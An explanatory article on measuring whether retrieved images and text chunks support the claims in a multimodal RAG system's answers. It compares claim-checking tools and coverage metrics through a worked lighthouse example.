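# Cross-modal grounding in multimodal retrieval: measuring whether retrieved images and text support a model's claims

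## Retrieved evidence and what it means for it to support a claim

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches items from a collection and gives them to a language model along with a question to answer. Multimodal RAG fetches images as well as text. A language model without retrieval works only from its training data, which goes out of date, and it sometimes produces false statements that read like true ones (hallucination). Fetching evidence should reduce both problems. It also gives readers something to check the answer against, provided the evidence supports the answer. Cross-modal grounding is support that may come from images, text or both.

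### How a multimodal RAG system produces an answer

The collection might be an encyclopedia, a company's PDF reports or a shelf of medical atlases. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts long documents into text chunks, passages retrieved as single units, and stores them with the images. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the general scheme for making both searchable. An encoder turns each document *d* into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar content has nearby vectors. The question *q* becomes a vector in the same space, and a scoring function *s*(*q*, *d*) compares the two. The system keeps every document whose score reaches a threshold, which can differ between images and text.

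Many systems instead keep a fixed number of items, the top *k*. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji and Ng, 2025), a set of tests for such systems, retrieves up to five images and five text chunks per question. A search with a fixed *k* returns *k* items even when the collection holds nothing useful. The system then passes the retrieved items and the question to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text.

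Suppose someone asks what the lighthouse at Tarn Head, an invented place, looks like and when it opened. The search returns a photograph of a white tower with a red band, a text chunk giving 1884 as the opening year, and another about the keepers' families. The VLM answers that the lighthouse is a white tower with a red band, opened in 1884, and is 31 metres high, but none of the retrieved items gives the height.

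The search step ran before the model wrote this answer, so it could estimate which items resembled the question but not whether they would support any sentence in the answer.

### Three ways to make an image searchable

Text can be indexed directly, but images need an extra step. *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG* (Zhang, 2026) groups the options for this step into three categories.

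The first is a shared embedding, a single vector space for images and text. The standard example is CLIP (2021), which was trained on captioned images to place the vectors of matching pairs close together and those of mismatched pairs far apart. A search can then compare a typed question directly with a photograph. Squeezing a picture into one vector can lose small details, and the encoder may also represent the collection's kind of picture poorly. *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content* (Zafeiriou, Koulouris and Maglogiannis, 2026) tested five image-text encoders on 10,421 figures from atlases of forensic pathology, dentistry and geology. It scored the first five results for each query from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the best matches came first. The best encoder scores in the three fields were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.27, respectively.

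A written caption is the second option. The system searches the caption as ordinary text and returns the image attached to it. The results depend on who wrote the caption. Searches of the atlas authors' own captions scored 0.85, 0.87 and 0.76 in the same tests, while searches of descriptions that a small VLM wrote from the pictures scored 0.41, 0.28 and 0.30. Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect that the small model lacked the specialist knowledge needed to name a finding. However, their queries named findings in the field's vocabulary, which favours any method that matches text. Even a good caption is a summary, and Zhang points out that descriptions of charts and tables tend to lose exact numbers and the relations between them.

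The third option is to store a picture of the whole page. This avoids text extraction, which often loses information. *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists axes, bar lengths and colour codes among the losses. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned seven million Wikipedia articles into about 30 million screenshot tiles and correctly answered 78.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The better of two text-extraction tools reached 71.6% and the other 60.7%, so the choice of extraction tool mattered more than the switch from the better tool to pictures.

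In *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for scientific papers. Page images generally did worse than text, especially for text-heavy papers. They took the text from the papers' LaTeX source files, which preserve tables and equations. This probably explains part of the difference, because page images compare best with badly extracted text. They acknowledge that the finding did not carry over to ViDoRe, another document benchmark. A page is also a coarse unit of evidence, since a reader who knows that page 12 supports a claim must still find the supporting passage or figure.

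Combining the methods tends to improve retrieval. In *BayesRAG* (2026), a system that searched text chunks, cropped images and page screenshots together found 76.6% of the needed evidence within its top 20 results on a benchmark of long documents. Without the screenshots, the figure fell to 66.3%, without the cropped images to 62.6%, and without the text to 60.5%.

These choices affect any later measurement of support because they determine what counts as an "image". A screenshot of a page of prose is an image only in file format, and a VLM that draws a fact from it is reading text rather than interpreting a scene. Similarly, if the VLM receives a photograph with its caption, a date in the answer may come from the caption, and a judge who sees only the photograph will find no support for it. An evaluation therefore has to state whether the retrieved item includes the caption.

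### Relevance, support, use and truth

Relevance, support, use and truth are easy to confuse, partly because they often coincide. Relevance relates a retrieved item to the question. Support relates the item to a claim, which is a minimal statement taken from the answer that someone can check on its own. Use relates the item to the process that produced the answer. Truth relates the claim to the world.

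The text chunk about the keepers' families is relevant because it concerns the right lighthouse, but it supports none of the claims in the answer. *MRAG-BENCH* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a real passage. The question shows a strawberry and asks what is unlikely to happen when the fruit goes bad. A text search returns an encyclopedia sentence about the strawberry as a hybrid species in the rose family. The sentence is correct and on topic but does not help answer the question, while pictures of rotting strawberries do. The graders in the atlas study reserved a score of 1 out of 3 for figures that were on the topic of the query but did not show the finding.

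The same study gives a small example of how results can become more relevant without becoming better evidence. When Zafeiriou and colleagues added the section heading and the nearest paragraph to each caption, the topic score of the dental results rose from 0.448 to 0.489, but their graded score fell slightly, from 0.869 to 0.840.

Evidence can also support a claim without being relevant to the question. If the answer includes the off-topic claim that the keepers' cottage has a slate roof, a photograph of the cottage supports that claim but doesn't help answer the question.

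Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the retrieved evidence supports it. The height of 31 metres may be correct, recalled from the model's training data, even though no retrieved item supports it. If the text chunk had misprinted the opening year as 1848, an answer repeating that year would be fully supported but wrong. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) based their test on this distinction in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Given a source P and a statement s, they ask whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately leave open whether P is right, and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

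*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a diagnostic tool for text-only RAG, classifies claims by both properties and names the resulting types. It counts a claim as correct if a reference answer supports it.

| | Some retrieved text chunk supports the claim | No retrieved text chunk supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is correct | Correct and supported | "Self-knowledge" |
| Claim is incorrect | "Noise sensitivity" | "Hallucination" |

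The name "self-knowledge" is slightly stronger than the test justifies. The test establishes only that the claim is correct and that the checker found no support for it. A lucky guess, or a claim whose support the checker overlooked, would also be counted as self-knowledge.

Use is the hardest of the four to observe. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The document may have produced the answer, or the model might have written "Berlin" anyway and then attached a document that agreed. The answer and citation are identical in both cases, so finding out takes an experiment, such as removing the document to see whether the answer changes. An item can also influence an answer that it does not support. If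 the chunk about the families mentions that a keeper moved in during 1879, and the model infers from this that the lighthouse opened that year, the model has used the chunk, but the chunk does not support the claim.

### Supported, contradicted or neutral

An item supports a claim if anyone who accepts what the item shows or says must also accept the claim. Researchers call this relation entailment, a term borrowed from logic for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A person or model labels each item as supporting a claim, contradicting it, or neutral, which means it does neither. For example, the photograph of Tarn Head supports the claim that the tower has a red band, contradicts the claim that the tower is white all over, and is neutral towards the claim about the opening year.

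Evidence can be neutral towards a claim whether or not it is about the right subject. A photograph of a different lighthouse is neutral towards the opening year, and so is a long history of Tarn Head that omits it. The label also does not indicate whether a claim is true. The height of 31 metres may be correct even though all three retrieved items are neutral towards it.

The word "must" in the definition has to be read somewhat loosely in practice. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the judge has to do the addition and know that those three films make up the trilogy. Their definition therefore asks whether an ordinary reader would agree "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the evaluation decides how strict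 to be. Two teams that choose different levels can report different support rates for the same answers.

### What a photograph can support

A judge can compare a claim with what a sentence asserts, but a photograph shows many facts without asserting any of them. The picture of the lighthouse would support claims about the weather, the number of windows facing the camera and the state of the paint, although nobody took it to make any of those points.

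A claim's label can change when a photograph replaces its caption as the evidence. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that a man and a woman are inside a church. The claim is neutral given the caption "A man and woman getting married", which neither supports nor contradicts it, but the photograph contradicts it by showing the couple outdoors in sunlight. When annotators rechecked the neutral claims in the dataset's validation and test sets against the photographs, 39% of the labels changed to supported or contradicted. An earlier check of 150 neutral claims, in *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), found 30.6% of the labels wrong for the same reason.

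Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge each claim first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. The majority label changed for 51.1% of 225 claims. The claims were chosen so that all three labels would be well represented, so this figure doesn't show how often such changes happen in general. More surprisingly, disagreement among the judges rose for 85 claims and fell for 63. One would expect the extra detail in a photograph to settle disagreements, but it also gave people more to interpret differently.

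The captions in these datasets describe everyday visible scenes, so they are of little use for studying the facts that a photograph leaves out, which are easier to reason about through examples. The photograph of Tarn Head does not contain the name Tarn Head. A judge who recognises the tower can supply the name only from memory, and the same picture would be neutral for a judge who had never seen the place. The photograph also does not show the opening year unless a date stone is legible over the door, in which case the writing on the stone supports the claim. Charts and scanned pages can support names and dates quite easily because they also contain writing.

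Claims that something is absent are also hard to support with images. A photograph that shows no fence does not establish that the site is unfenced, since a fence may stand behind the tower, but a visible fence contradicts the claim. A text chunk, however, can state that the site is unfenced. Claims about habits and surroundings are similarly hard to support with images. In an illustration by Ji and Ng, the retrieved images support several claims about traits but not a claim about "high-altitude environments."

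### From text checkers to image checkers

Claim-by-claim checking was first applied to text. Ru and colleagues introduced RAGChecker in 2024 because a long answer usually mixes correct and incorrect statements, and a single score for the whole answer does not show which statements are correct. Their tool uses a language model to split the answer into claims and decide whether the retrieved text entails each one.

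Such a tool cannot directly handle a photograph. Someone could caption the photograph first and check the claims against the caption, but the relabelling studies show that many claims the photograph supports or contradicts would then be labelled neutral. Ji and Ng's extension, MM-RAGChecker, therefore has a model judge each claim directly against the image, as well as against each text chunk. It also separates contradicted claims from neutral ones, which RAGChecker's yes-or-no test groups together. The model can make mistakes both in interpreting the image and in deciding what follows from it.

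## Checking each claim against each image and text chunk

MM-RAGChecker splits an answer into claims, labels each claim against every retrieved item, and then combines the labels for each claim into one. Most of the support measures in *MRAG-Suite* depend on these labels, so a poor choice at any step affects the scores.

### Splitting, labelling and combining

The tool splits the answer into claims with simple rules and has a language model break up compound clauses, such as numerical comparisons. Each claim has to make sense on its own because the judge rates it separately. If an answer describes a desk and then adds "It is made of wood", that sentence alone does not identify the object. *RAG-Check* (Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2025) has a language model replace "it" with "the desk" before checking starts.

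Splitting methods vary widely in how many claims they find. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), four methods extracted between 7,475 and 29,036 claims from the same set of about 6,500 sentences. The counts differ partly because some methods discard many more sentences as containing nothing to check. Splitting does seem to make checking more accurate. In *RefChecker* (2024), which covers a text-only checker, judging short subject-relation-object statements improved agreement with human labels by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with judging whole answers. Judging whole sentences improved it by only about 5 points.

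In the labelling step, a judge model gives each pair one of the three labels, using the image itself rather than a caption. By default, the tool checks only the top three images and top three text chunks, although the experiments in *MRAG-Suite* allow up to five of each. With the default limit, a claim that only the fourth image supports would count as unsupported.

The judge's instructions determine how much of a claim an item has to cover, such as whether a text chunk that gives only a year can support a claim that gives a month and a year. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs the judge to accept a document that supports the gist of a claim even if secondary details are missing. In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) told their human annotators to reject any claim that a text supports only in part.

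The last step combines the labels by applying these rules in order:

1. If at least one item supports the claim, the claim is supported.
2. If no item supports the claim and at least one contradicts it, the claim is contradicted.
3. If every item is neutral, the claim is neutral.

### The support table for a lighthouse answer

This example uses another invented lighthouse, unrelated to Tarn Head. Someone asks a system to describe it, and the search returns three images (I1 to I3) and three text chunks (t1 to t3). Each image is a photograph with a label naming the lighthouse, and the judge also sees the label.

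I1 is a drone photograph of the upper part of the tower. I2 shows the foot of the tower and a cottage with a green door, and I3 shows fishing boats in the harbour below. The chunk t1 describes the tower's red and white bands and gives 1986 as the year of its automation, when machinery replaced the keepers. The other two chunks are about ferry times and lighthouse lenses.

The answer makes six claims. In the support table below, S means the item supports the claim, C means it contradicts the claim, and N means it is neutral.

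| Claim | I1 | I2 | I3 | t1 | t2 | t3 | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: The tower has red and white bands | S | N | N | S | N | N | Supported |
| c2: A railed gallery rings the lantern | S | N | N | N | N | N | Supported |
| c3: A cottage stands beside the tower | N | S | N | N | N | N | Supported |
| c4: The lighthouse was automated in 1986 | N | N | N | S | N | N | Supported |
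| c5: It is the tallest lighthouse on the coast | N | N | N | N | N | N | Neutral |
| c6: The cottage door is blue | N | C | N | N | N | N | Contradicted |

*MRAG-Suite* defines faithfulness as the share of claims with the combined label "supported", which here is 4/6, or 67%. Despite its name, this score does not measure whether the model used the retrieved evidence, so c4 counts in full even if the model ignored t1.

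The score also depends on how the splitter divides the answer. If it had merged c3 and c6 into "a cottage with a blue door stands beside the tower", the merged claim would fail and faithfulness would be 3/5, or 60%. If it had instead split c1 into separate claims about red bands and white bands, the score would be 5/7, or 71%. A fair comparison of two systems therefore requires using the same splitter for both.

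MM-RAGChecker's overall hallucination rate counts only neutral claims, so it is 1/6 here. The contradicted claim c6 adds to neither that rate nor the faithfulness score. *RefChecker* counts neutral and contradicted claims together, which would give 2/6.

Some published results do not fit these formulas. On the MRAG-Bench questions, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a faithfulness of 62.6% and a hallucination rate of 45.2%, which add up to 107.8%. The total cannot exceed 100%, because both are shares of the same set of claims and no claim can have two combined labels. The same model has a "self-knowledge" score of 12.4%, defined as the share of supported claims that no retrieved item supports. Under the combining rule, a claim is supported only if some item supports it, so this score should always be zero. The published scores may depend on a reference answer used to determine which claims are correct,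 as RAGChecker's do, but the formula in *MRAG-Suite* does not include one.

### One supporting item outweighs any number of contradictions

Suppose the chunk about ferry times also mentioned that the lighthouse was automated in 1991. The judge would enter a C for t2 in the row for c4, but t1 would still support the claim. The combined label and the faithfulness score would stay the same, so anyone who saw only the score would not learn that the sources disagree.

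Other designs report the disagreement as a separate verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to return "conflicting" when some passages establish a claim, others contradict it, and nothing resolves the difference, such as a later date or a published correction. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a fact-checking competition, has a similar verdict for claims that combine images and text.

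Giving contradiction priority instead would not solve the problem. *RefChecker* does this across claims, labelling a whole answer as contradicted if any claim in it is contradicted. Applying the same rule across retrieved items would reject c4 because t2 contradicts it, even if t2 were the chunk with the misprint.

The rule also lets the judge's false positives accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly reports support in 5% of neutral pairs and its errors are independent. An unsupported claim would then have a 26% chance of passing with six retrieved items and a 40% chance with ten. Retrieving more items can therefore raise the faithfulness score without improving the evidence.

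### RAG-Check and MiRAGE

RAG-Check evaluates the search and the answer separately, and its tests cover only retrieved images. It evaluates the search by giving each image a relevancy score from 0 to 1 for how well it suits the question. A low score for the harbour photograph would suggest a poor search result but would not show whether any claim in the answer has support.

Mortaheb and colleagues trained the relevancy model to judge whether a statement fits an image, using images paired with one true and one false statement. They then used it to rate whether an image suits a question, which seems to work reasonably well. On 1,000 questions, they measured how often the model ordered pairs of images as human raters did, giving more weight to pairs that the raters scored further apart. The relevancy model scored 0.879 and the best version of CLIP scored 0.689.

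They also report that selecting images with the relevancy model raised the average relevancy of the five results from 30–41% to 71–89.5%. This is weaker evidence, since the same model selected the images and graded them. Selecting images this way also took 35 times as much computation as a CLIP search.

RAG-Check scores the correctness of each statement in the answer against all the retrieved images at once, unless the statement refers to a particular image. The tests used 0.7 as the threshold for calling a statement correct. The checker only labels statements correct or incorrect, so it cannot distinguish the contradicted c6 from the neutral c5. It would also reject c4, because only a text chunk supports that claim, and would accept at most c1, c2 and c3.

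Before scoring, RAG-Check sets aside statements it classes as subjective. It identifies them partly by searching for words such as "might", "important" and "better". The list also includes "some" and "many", which often occur in factual statements. The filter would exclude "Some of the tower's windows face the sea", although a photograph could show whether that is true.

MiRAGE covers text, images, audio and video. Alongside a separate score for citations, it has a measure called InfoF1, which also takes account of what the answer leaves out. One part, InfoP, is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports. The other, InfoR, is the share of claims on a reference list that appear in the answer. InfoF1 is their harmonic mean:

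InfoF1 = 2 × InfoP × InfoR / (InfoP + InfoR)

Suppose the reference list for the lighthouse has five entries: the bands, the cottage, the automation in 1986, the opening year and the granite walls. The answer contains three of them, so its InfoR is 3/5. With an InfoP of 4/6, its InfoF1 is 0.63. A one-sentence answer that mentioned only the bands would have a perfect InfoP but an InfoR of 1/5, and its InfoF1 would be 0.33, so a system could not score well just by saying little. MM-RAGChecker has a measure like InfoR, called claim recall, but reports it separately from faithfulness.

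The two tools also use different evidence. Martin and colleagues checked claims against all the documents annotators had marked as relevant to the topic, whether or not the system had retrieved them. If one of those documents called the lighthouse the tallest on the coast, c5 would count towards InfoP even though none of the six retrieved items supports it. A high InfoP therefore means that the topic's documents support the answer, but the search may have missed those documents.

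### A claim that needs an image and a text chunk together

Suppose instead that t1 stated only that the banded lighthouse on the island was automated in 1986, without naming the lighthouse or describing its tower. The label on I1 places the pictured lighthouse on the same island, and the photograph shows its bands. Anyone who accepts both items must accept c4, the claim that this lighthouse was automated in 1986.

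Neither item is enough by itself. The chunk does not establish that this lighthouse is the banded one, and the photograph contains nothing about automation. The judge would correctly label both pairs neutral, so the combining rule would label c4 neutral. I1 would still support claim c1, so faithfulness would fall from 4/6 to 3/6. Every label in the table would be correct, but c4 would count as unsupported even though the chunk and the photograph together establish it.

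Let *s*(*c*, *X*) be 1 when evidence *X* supports a claim *c* and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be the set of retrieved items. Item-by-item checking computes the highest value of *s*(*c*, *e*) over the single items *e* in *E*. Joint checking computes *s*(*c*, *E*), which is 1 when all the items taken together support the claim. With a perfect judge and no conflicting items, the joint value is never lower, because adding evidence does not cancel support. It is higher exactly when the items support the claim together but no single item does.

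Martin and colleagues define InfoP in the joint form and acknowledge that the item-by-item version cannot evaluate inferences across sources. Their automatic implementation still checks the source documents item by item because this needs less computation, so it would fail on c4 for the same reason as MM-RAGChecker.

Splitting c4 further would not help either, because it is already a minimal claim. *CLATTER* (2025) describes a procedure for text in which a judge divides a claim into its smallest parts, checks each part, and then checks combinations of parts. This works for a compound claim such as "the tower is banded and was automated in 1986", where different items can support the two halves. For c4, the missing link is that this lighthouse is the banded one, and that has to come from the evidence.

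Whether c4 needs joint checking also depends on how the collection was divided. If the system had stored the photograph and the passage as one illustrated page, a single item would support the claim. *MAVIS* (2025), a test of source attribution, uses separate judging models for text, images and documents containing both. The judge for mixed documents can combine a picture with the text beside it, but it would still miss a link between two separate documents.

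It is unclear how often real answers contain such claims. *Piecing It All Together* (Wang, Rangapur et al., 2024) presents a dataset of 15,569 claims with evidence from text, images and tables, and 62% of the claims have more than one piece of evidence. Many of the claims were made harder by replacing a name with a description, much as t1 now refers to "the banded lighthouse". The dataset shows that such claims are easy to construct, but it doesn't measure how often a system would make them unprompted.

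*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,863 questions intended to require both images and text. GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, answered 49.8% of them exactly when given only the correct texts, 50.2% with only the correct images and 66.1% with both. The results for the five types of question suggest that most of the benefit does not come from combining images and text, although these totals seem to show that it does.

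| Type of question | Correct texts only | Correct images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify something from its appearance, then find a fact in text | 75.7% | 30.9% | 77.3% |
| Identify something from text, then find a visual detail | 31.1% | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| Move from appearance to text and back to a visual detail | 39.4% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Find what several pictured things have in common | 81.1% | 43.5% | 82.9% |
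| Compare a set of images | 17.0% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

For every type, either the texts or the images alone scored no more than two points below the two together. Most of the overall gain from using both arises because some questions depend mainly on text and others on images. Cai and colleagues partly explain why one kind alone scores so well by noting that the correct image reveals which object the question is about, so the model can skip the reasoning that would have identified it. Similarly, for c4, a model given only the reworded t1 might assume that its lighthouse is the right one and answer "1986", although t1 alone does not support the claim. A correct answer from one kind of evidence therefore does not prove that this evidence was sufficient.

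*CRIT* (2026) similarly notes that in earlier datasets for multi-step reasoning, images or text alone often supply the necessary information. A test of whether a model can check a claim against images and text together must use claims that annotators have confirmed require both.

### The costs of checking items together

A joint checker gives the judge a claim and all the retrieved items at once. For the lighthouse answer, this takes six calls to the judge instead of 36, but each call is longer. The longer calls are manageable with a few photographs but not always with long documents or video. To test an older text measure on videos, Martin and colleagues had to fit all the cited videos into one call. Whenever the computer ran out of memory, their program halved the number of frames per second and tried again. They warn that extreme reductions in frame rate limit how well the judge performs.

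Even when everything fits, the judge may not combine the evidence correctly. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* reviewed 80 claims and found that the judge, which had the surrounding text, wrongly rejected two that drew on several parts of it because one sentence did not contain all the details. In tests by Wang and colleagues that involved images and tables, the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.2 out of 100 on claims with one piece of evidence and 65.9 on claims with three.

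A judge can also combine items that do not belong together. If the island had two banded lighthouses, I1 and the reworded t1 would no longer support c4 together, because the chunk might refer to the other lighthouse. The judge has to confirm that both items concern the same thing. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* require a check of identity and evidence for the whole claim. Item-by-item checking avoids this mistake because it never combines items.

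Finally, a joint label does not show which items supported the claim. A "supported" label for c4 leaves the cells for I1 and t1 empty, and counting the useful images or text chunks requires those cells. To address this, *From Evidence to Judgment* has the judge list documents that support a claim individually and also look for documents that support it together.

An evaluator could combine the two methods with few extra calls by filling in the table item by item, then running a joint check only on the claims that remain neutral. In the reworded example, these are c4 and c5, so the joint check adds two calls to the original 36. If c4 passes, testing the nine pairs of one image and one text chunk would identify I1 and t1 as its support.

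A text-only result suggests that the second check is worthwhile. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 230 claims that people made while solving logic problems and that did not follow from the premises they cited. Of these claims, 191 (83%) followed from the problem's full set of premises, which shows that checking against incomplete evidence can reject many claims that the full evidence supports. The share is probably much lower for ordinary answers, because logic problems are designed to make people combine premises.

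### Judging the image or a caption

Joint checking is easier if every item is text. A system can caption each image once, store the captions and give them to a text judge together with the chunks. In the reworded example, the caption "a lighthouse with red and white bands" and t1 would fit into one short prompt. However, the judge can use only what the caption mentions and can't check the caption against the image.

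An evaluator cannot choose a captioning model just by its score on ordinary image questions. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests captions with 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, which a language model has to answer from the captions alone. Some VLMs that were nearly equal at answering questions about images differed greatly in how useful their captions were, with drops of up to 32%.

Caption errors are especially troublesome when the judge uses the same captions as the system that wrote the answer. Mortaheb and colleagues point out that many systems turn images into text before answering, which can introduce false details. Suppose a caption for I2 wrongly mentions a cottage with a blue door. The model repeats the detail in c6, and a judge working from that caption labels c6 supported. RAG-Check and MM-RAGChecker compare the claim with the photograph, so they can catch the error.

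An omission has the opposite effect. If the caption for I1 described the bands but left out the gallery, the judge would label c2 neutral. With both faulty captions, the judge would label c1, c3, c4 and c6 supported. Faithfulness would still be 4/6, as in the original table, although two of the six labels would be wrong.

Martin and colleagues compared the two approaches on articles about videos, using human-written lists of facts as the text substitute. They measured how closely each version of InfoP's ranking of three versions of a system matched the ranking from people who had checked the claims against the videos. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), direct checking scored 0.73 and checking against the lists scored −0.07. With a different judging model, the scores were 0.20 and 0.07. The comparison covered only ten topics, so the exact figures are uncertain,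 but direct checking scored higher with both judging models. The lists did poorly partly because they left out facts in the videos. Martin and colleagues recommend text substitutes for quick checks and direct judging for a full evaluation.

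## Coverage measures for images and text chunks

The rows of the support table give a label for each claim, and the columns show which retrieved items support anything in the answer. Coverage measures summarise the columns, separately for images and text.

Ji and Ng define two of them. The image hit rate, VIS-Hit@k, is the share of the *k* retrieved images that support at least one claim:

VIS-Hit@k = (images that support at least one claim) / (images retrieved)

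The text miss rate, TXT-MissRate, is the share of the retrieved text chunks that support no claim:

TXT-MissRate = 1 − (text chunks that support at least one claim) / (text chunks retrieved)

In the lighthouse table, I1 and I2 each support at least one claim and I3 supports none, so the image hit rate is 2/3. Only one text chunk, t1, supports any claim, so the text miss rate is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The image and text figures are both 2/3, but they don't show equal performance because the first is a hit rate and the second is a miss rate. The text hit rate is 1/3, half the image hit rate. The published figures match whenever the two hit rates add up to 1, so they would match even if every image supported a claim and no text chunk did. Comparing the two requires first subtracting the text miss rate from 1.

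Neither rate accounts for contradictions. I2 counts as a hit because it supports c3, even though it contradicts c6. If the answer had mentioned only the colour of the cottage door, I2 would count as a miss, just like an irrelevant picture, even though it is the only item that shows the claim is wrong.

### Three measures called "context precision"

Ji and Ng also combine images and text in a single score, context precision, the share of all retrieved items that support at least one claim. For the lighthouse answer, it is 3/6. For images alone, it equals VIS-Hit@k, and for text alone, it equals 1 − TXT-MissRate. Ji and Ng describe the supporting items as "used", although the table shows only that they support a claim.

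The name "context precision" comes from text-only evaluation, where it means something different. Ru and colleagues count a text chunk as relevant if it supports at least one claim in a reference answer, regardless of the system's own answer. Suppose the chunk about lenses also gave the year the lighthouse opened, and the reference answer included that year. The chunk would count towards their measure but not towards Ji and Ng's, because the system's answer never mentions the opening year.

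The difference matters when working out which part of a system needs fixing. In the tests by Ru and colleagues, context precision was 52.3% for a keyword search and 61.8% for a vector search, whichever of four language models wrote the answers. In *MRAG-Suite*, the text score on chart questions changed with the VLM: 31.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 22.3% for LLaVa-v1.6-34B and 15.0% for Claude 3.5. A low text score may mean that the search was poor, or that the model wrote about something other than what the search found.

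A third version, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), also depends on the order of the results:

ContextPrecision@K = (1/K) × the sum, over ranks *k* from 1 to K, of Precision@k × rel(*k*)

Here rel(*k*) is 1 if the item at rank *k* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and Precision@k is the share of relevant items among the first *k*. If the first two of three images are relevant, the score is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. If the irrelevant image comes first, the score falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39. A version that ignores order would give 0.67 in both cases.

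### Whether the search found the gold evidence

Search evaluation already had a measure called Hit@k, and it does not involve the answer at all. Annotators mark the items in the collection that contain the answer, known as the gold evidence, and the evaluator checks whether the search returned them. Cai and colleagues give the usual definitions. For one question, let *G* be the set of gold items and *R* the top *k* results:

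- Hit@k = 1 if *R* contains at least one item from *G*, and 0 otherwise
- Recall@k = (items in both *R* and *G*) / (items in *G*)
- Precision@k = (items in both *R* and *G*) / *k*

The evaluator then averages each score over all the questions. Mean reciprocal rank is a related measure that depends on the order of the retrieved items. It gives a question a score of 1 if the first gold item is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3, and so on.

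The name VIS-Hit@k is therefore misleading. It measures the share of retrieved items that support a claim in the answer, so it is closest to precision@k, the share of retrieved items that are gold. The word "coverage" can also mislead. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey of multimodal RAG for documents, uses "retrieval coverage" to mean recall@k, the share of gold items that are retrieved.

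A variation on the lighthouse example shows how the two kinds of measure differ. Suppose the question had asked only what the tower looks like, and the search had returned a close-up of its granite wall instead of the harbour photograph. Annotators mark I1 and the close-up as gold, and the answer makes the same six claims as before. Image Precision@3 and VIS-Hit@3 are both 2/3, but they count different images. Precision@3 counts the close-up, which is gold but supports no claim because the answer never mentions granite. VIS-Hit@3 instead counts I2, which supports the claim about the cottage but isn't gold because the question was only about the tower.

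In a more extreme case, the search returns three photographs of the wrong lighthouse, and the model describes something visible in each. Hit@3 is 0 because none of the photographs is a gold image, but VIS-Hit@3 is 3/3. An answer can therefore have a high image hit rate and still be about the wrong subject.

Hit@k has a weakness too, because it gives full credit for a single gold item. Cai and colleagues tested a system called M²RAG on questions that need several pieces of evidence. Its top five results included at least one gold item for 71.0% of the questions, but on average they contained only 32.2% of the gold items (recall@5). M²RAG, which uses GPT-4o to write its answers, answered 14.2% of the questions exactly, while GPT-4o without retrieval answered 24.3%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant results. The gap between Hit@5 and recall@5 was largest for questions that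 compare a set of images, at 85.9% and 27.8%, and only 4.8% of the answers to those questions were exactly right.

A stricter definition of a hit removes part of this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues present Double-Bench, a 2026 benchmark with 5,168 questions about 3,276 documents. For a question that takes several steps, they count a hit only if the search returns at least one gold page for every step. They also had every page of each document searched for evidence, because many benchmarks mark a single page as gold and count other pages with the same information as errors.

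Even with the stricter definition, the system that found the most evidence did not give the most correct answers. A simple system that combined a page-image search with one call to GPT-4o had a hit@5 of 79.5% and answered 60.4% of the questions correctly. MDocAgent, which passes the retrieved pages through several cooperating models, had a hit@5 of 68.8% but answered 64.5% correctly. This may be partly because MDocAgent handles the pages better. It also tries to answer nearly every question, even when the search failed, so some of its correct answers may have had no retrieved support. The other two systems had lower hit rates and fewer correct answers, and Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is still the main bottleneck.

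*Beyond Relevance* (2026) examines the same relationship with measures that check claims against evidence. It tests one system for writing articles about videos with ten search setups. Better retrieval was associated with a higher InfoP, MiRAGE's support score, but the expected link with InfoR, its completeness score, was less clear. The suggested reason is that the model tends to answer from stored knowledge instead of the retrieved videos, so better search results need not lead to fuller answers. With only one system and one dataset, this is limited evidence about images.

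### Scoring image search and text search separately

Evaluators began scoring each kind of evidence separately early on. *Evaluating Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a guide from LlamaIndex, which makes software for building RAG systems, recommends calculating the usual search measures once for text and once for images. In its example, the hit rate is 0.95 for text and 0.88 for images, and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.88 for text and 0.75 for images. The guide doesn't name a dataset, so these numbers are only illustrative.

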